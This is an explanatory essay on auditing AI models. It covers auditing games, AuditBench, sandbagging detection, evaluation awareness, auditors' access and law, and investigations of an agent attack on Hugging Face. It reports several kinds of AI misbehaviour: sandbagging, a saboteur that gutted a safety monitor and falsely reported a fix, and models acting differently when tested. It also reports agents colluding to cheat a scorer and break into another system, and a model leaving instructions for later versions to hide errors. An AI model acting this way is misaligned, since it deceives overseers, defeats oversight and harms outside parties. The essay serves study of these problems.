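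Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth had neither and failed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the training data. That makes sense, because the data included documents describing the biases, so a team that searched it well could read about them. No team had the weights without the data, so the game doesn't show how much a team could have found with the weights alone.

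People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model that starts afresh each time can play it repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator, a language model with tools for chatting with the target, searching its training data and reading its activations. It won the same game in 13% of attempts, and its main weakness was fixating on early ideas. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. In one run, the investigator found signs in the activations that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the target. Both figures may be too high for other models, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the investigator.

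### AuditBench

Auditing a single model can't show which methods work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, planting each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious. Others appear only in certain situations. One is to give only praise when the user is an Anthropic researcher, and another is to favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

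Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them then received weaker or stronger training to stop them admitting it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts before this training, and about 2% after the stronger form.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations (chat alone, and chat with each of 12 tools) and ran each 16 times per model, so each overall percentage comes from 896 runs.

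| What the investigator had | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages the model wrote in the role of a user, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus control over the first words of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
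| Chat, plus activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool has the model continue a piece of raw text instead of answering questions as an assistant. The model may then reproduce what it read in training. This worked in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, but was much less useful on models that had learned from conversations, so its success depends partly on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

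The investigator found the favouritism towards Anthropic by having the model write a user's messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how it treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment training. It rarely found the behaviour through chat alone.

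Five of the tools read or altered activations. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. These averages include the honesty tool, which lowered the rate on every type of model.

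Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into labelled components, helped little overall but were useful in particular cases. They raised the number of runs, out of 16, that found one model's bias against AI regulation from 1 to 8. Activation Oracles, which describe activations in words, raised it to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. On the hardest type of model, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

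### Good tools that don't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained the necessary clue. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the investigator, who sometimes didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs with the plain text-continuation tool, the investigator never tried it.

Other tools hindered the investigator. Models with activations shifted towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as with chat alone.

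A relevant clue may not lead an investigator to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. An SAE component for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems was relevant, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this may become less of a problem as AI investigators become more capable. For now, a tool's accuracy when tested on its own is a poor guide to how useful it will be in an audit.

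### Ten guesses without an answer key

A run in AuditBench counts as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses is right. With the best tool, 58 of 100 runs would succeed. If each of those contained only one correct guess, 942 of the 1,000 guesses would be wrong. A real auditor has no judge to identify the correct guesses, so she would have to test them all, and in 42 of the runs all ten would be wrong.

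Such tests produce errors of their own. Suppose a follow-up test wrongly confirms a false guess 5% of the time. For a model with nothing to hide, the chance that at least one of ten guesses passes is

$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$

AuditBench can't show how often this happens, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the investigator is told to look for one. The models may also have real faults left over from Llama's original training, and finding one counts as a miss.

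Repeating the audit helps less than the averages suggest, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. Chat alone identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. If every run with chat alone had an independent 35.5% chance of success, at least one of 16 runs would find the behaviour 99.9% of the time. In practice, an auditor may miss a hard-to-find behaviour in all 16.

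### Deliberate underperformance

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards they need. If a model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, it could be given too few safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners studied whether auditors could detect sandbagging, and included innocent models so that false alarms would count. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five models, two of which scored below their ability on some tests. The team that made the models could restore the full performance of those two by putting a secret key in the input, which proved that they could do better. The team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to confuse the auditors.

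| Model | What it was | Auditors' suspicion, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

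In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the activations. They classified only Oak correctly and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes correctly signalled deception in one of the two underperforming models. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

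In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test raised its scores sharply, which revealed that it had been hiding its ability. This time the auditors judged two of the five models correctly, Cedar and Maple, but they changed their verdict on Oak and got it wrong. They ran out of time to try the same training on Oak's hacking exercises, where later analysis showed it would probably have worked.

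Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming, so a rise in scores doesn't prove that a model was holding back. That may not matter to a developer who only needs to know what a model can do at its best, and Taylor and colleagues recommend the method for that purpose in the short term. They caution that two models built from the same base are limited evidence, and that a model pursuing a goal of its own might be harder to restore to full performance than one with a built-in key.

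### Testing an audit before release

Anthropic has also tested a lighter version of the audit it runs on new models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. When one of the three was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it removed everything the monitor was supposed to detect and reported that it had fixed the problem.

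Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two innocent models.

On its own, Petri exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged individual conversations with the other two, but those warnings were lost when the program averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The auditor found these two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Even the innocent versions misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. On the other hand, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade the audit. The result is therefore evidence that the audit catches open sabotage, but offers little reassurance about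 a model that hides it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can conceal behaviour from an auditor without lying, by behaving well whenever it recognises an audit. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public weights and found that, in all six, the activations of at least some layers distinguished tests from ordinary use. Like any probe result, this shows that the information is present, but not that it affects behaviour.

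The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other work in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely. It also cites experiments that increased or reduced this awareness by altering activations, and the effects differed between models in size and even direction. Awareness is harder to study when it never appears in the model's text.

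One response is to make audits look more like real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code. This raised the audits' realism win rate, a measure of how well they pass for real use, from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating on coding tasks didn't change significantly. Recognising an audit may not have affected the models' behaviour, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise.

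Auditors can also alter the model's activations so that it behaves as if nobody were testing it. In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write code in one style during tests and another in normal use, then used this method to make it write in its normal style during a test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic similarly suppressed activations related to recognising tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that the ordinary results had been somewhat too favourable. This seems a more promising use of internal readings than looking for an unknown behaviour, because the researchers know what they want to change. But suppressing activations can also damage a model in other ways, and that damage may have caused some of the extra misbehaviour.

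In 2026 Anthropic reported that an outside evaluator had declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Developers can also monitor what models do outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and use. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of models recognising tests, but it can only find harmful behaviour after it has happened.

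### Planted and unplanted behaviour

All these games rely on behaviour that researchers planted, and nobody knows how closely it resembles behaviour that arises on its own. Planted behaviour may be easier to find. Julian Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that narrow training of this kind leaves traces in the activations that reveal its subject. A fault that developed gradually over a model's whole training might not leave such concentrated traces.

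Taylor and colleagues think real cases of concealment could be easier or harder to detect than those in the UK game. The models in that game learned to underperform directly, so they had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to hold back might reveal this in its chain of thought, at least if it had to plan the deception in words. The success rates in AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a 58% success rate there is not an estimate of the chance of finding an unknown fault in a commercial model.

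Automated audits also find behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that the auditing tool of that name, run on 14 leading models with 111 different starting instructions, drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. An earlier auditing agent helped Anthropic discover that Claude 4 models tended to drift into what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. Developers can investigate such findings, but nobody can say how much the audits missed, because there is no complete list of these models' behaviours to check the results against.

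## Who audits AI developers, and what are auditors allowed to see?

A company being audited usually decides what the auditors may see, unlike in an auditing game, where researchers decide. A few government institutes audit leading AI developers, but small research organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do much of the auditing, and they negotiate the terms of each audit separately.

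### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with only this access can send prompts and read the answers, but good answers tell her little about how the model would respond to prompts she didn't try. With the weights, she can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer, so she finds failures much faster. She can also train the model further. If a model refuses every request for help with a cyberattack, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but have learned to decline. A little extra training can remove the refusals and show which is true, and someone who stole the weights could remove them the same way. According to the summary in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, looking inside a model allows greater confidence in claims that it is safe.

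The auditing games support only part of this. Access to training data and permission to train the model both helped auditors find what models were hiding, but tools that read activations rarely beat good black-box tools. An auditor who can get only one extra kind of access should probably ask for the training data or permission to train the model.

Developers reply that leaked weights or lists of weaknesses would be dangerous, and that their training methods are valuable to competitors. Companies also fear that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

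These are good reasons to control how auditors see the material, but weaker reasons to withhold it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under agreed terms. They suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

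Auditors sometimes need to keep their tests secret from the developer. If an auditor sends test prompts through the developer's servers, the developer could read them and train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Three Google DeepMind researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by government bodies.

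Auditors' access is typically still fairly limited. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could query the final model and see its raw chain of thought. It could also query a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire. This is more than black-box access, but METR had to take the answers largely on trust, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

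### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company.

| Level | Access and time | Confidence | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of one system, mostly with information from the company | Conclusions about that system, if the company's information is right | Yes, the best current practice |
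| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a look at the company as a whole | Less dependence on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification | Auditors can rule out any deception large enough to matter | No |

A developer might claim to monitor everything its AI agents do inside the company. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor on examples that the developer supplies. At AAL-2, she might also read internal logs and interview the engineers. To reach AAL-4, she would have to establish that the logs are complete and that the company isn't running other agents that the monitor doesn't cover, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

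Audit results go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. The conclusions would lapse when those conditions change, for instance after a new release. They also want audits to cover a company's internal use of its models, because a dangerous model can do harm before its release.

The paper's co-authors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, so some of the people calling for more auditing would do it themselves. But they also call for stricter oversight of auditors, which would constrain their own work.

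### What the law requires

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring audits of AI developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to MINT Research, they must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from 1 January 2028. A compliance audit checks whether a company has met its legal duties, a narrower task than looking for unknown faults in its models.

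New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year earlier, on 1 January 2027. It relies on developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and does not require an outside audit.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concerned AI auditors. In its original form, SB 813 would have let state-designated private bodies certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. This defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek an audit, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

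The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. The developer doesn't set the scope of the evaluation. But the Commission can order one only if the documents it has obtained are insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks from the most capable models. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

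The US federal government relies on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Reporting an incident to the federal government is also voluntary, as Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

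### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

The incident that prompted his complaint is also the best example so far of outsiders trying to explain what AI agents did. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat and tried to get an automated scoring system to accept their answers. As part of this, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

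OpenAI invited Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. They could read the agents' messages and chains of thought. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site, and that two further visits brought the total to six days.

OpenAI also limited the investigators to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. For the other weeks, the public has only OpenAI's own account, a 38-page report that covers the whole period in less depth than the investigators' 91 pages on one week, according to The Indian Express.

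In just one week, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, far more than the three investigators could read. To get through them all in six eight-hour days, each investigator would have had to read about eight a minute, before looking at any chains of thought. They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

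This worked poorly. Greenblatt wrote that the AI readers' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wijk said the readers were "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were studying. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but wrote, "we are not confident we would have detected it". Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, though he expects that to change as models improve. Checking a few hundred random summaries by hand would show how often the AI readers made mistakes, but could easily miss a single decisive message.

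METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. METR was right to be cautious, because motives are harder to establish than actions. The logs are good evidence of what the agents did, and the agents could hardly have coordinated through the message board without writing their plans there. But chains of thought can omit what influenced a decision, and an AI that reads them uncritically will tend to repeat the reasons an agent gave. One agent, for example, wrote that it should obey the collective, hesitated, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Its text shows how the other agents persuaded it, but not necessarily why the persuasion worked.

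A stronger test would be to run similar agents again and tell them exactly how the scoring program works. If they no longer attacked other computers, that would support METR's explanation.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had just made a similar promise. In November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

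OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also covers conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and how to settle disputes. OpenAI says that assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation has a different task:

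| Assessor | Task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the employees whom assessors may interview |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | The first assessment covers one training run |
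| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | No published results on internal-only models |

The agreements give assessors material that outsiders rarely see. Apollo will get relevant code, records of training runs that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query a model at different stages of training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Access to training matters because some faults show up there. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for its later versions to hide errors from users.

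But the access is much more limited than an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six-week pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access. METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she explained that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would probably discourage anyone who wanted to report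 a problem discreetly.

Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees, so he is not a neutral witness, but he knew firsthand how such an investigation works.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Those are fair reasons to begin with a small pilot, but they don't show that the pilot keeps Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of that promise. He finds it plausible that they fulfill OpenAI's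 commitments under the White House Accord, as OpenAI says, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger promise.

### The dispute over Apollo's assessment

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a reply from Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research. Chen said the complaint mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

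Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Chen also said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where OpenAI limits auditors' access.

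The scope matters because Apollo is supposed to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind it.

Records of one training run are good evidence about the first claim, at least for that model, and may help with the last. They can't show what OpenAI's models did when employees used them for real work. OpenAI's announcement had promised Apollo a selection of "public and unreleased models", in the plural. If Meinke is right, the access is narrower than both the November agreement and Altman's pledge. Chen used the word "initial", so the rest may still follow.

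Nightingale's researchers think the access is insufficient for the four claims and expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful if it explained why. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

### Who pays, who redacts and who acts on the findings

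An auditor who depends on the developer for money has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

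Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. The assessment may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent audit.

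OpenAI can influence Transluce through more than money. It approves the Transluce staff who will work on site and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. It can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models used only inside OpenAI, which outsiders have no other way to examine. But Transluce controls the rest of the text, will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and can say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

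Apollo has similar rights, with an unusual restriction on publishing what it learns in conversation. If an engineer tells an assessor that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may also withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Assessors will find it hard to check why OpenAI withheld material they haven't seen.

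These terms are better than those of an earlier pilot, in which METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers found ways agents could evade monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

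After that review, OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the repairs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a weakness that attackers could use, as long as it has a limit. The same agreement should require a follow-up test, because otherwise the public has only the company's word that the problem was fixed.

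Assessors cannot stop a release themselves. Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Zico Kolter, a committee member, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that quotes the testimony, adds that details of when and why are lacking.

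A court may eventually see more than any of the assessors. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A judge in a lawsuit can order a company to hand over relevant internal documents, including messages that OpenAI's embedded assessors have no right to read.
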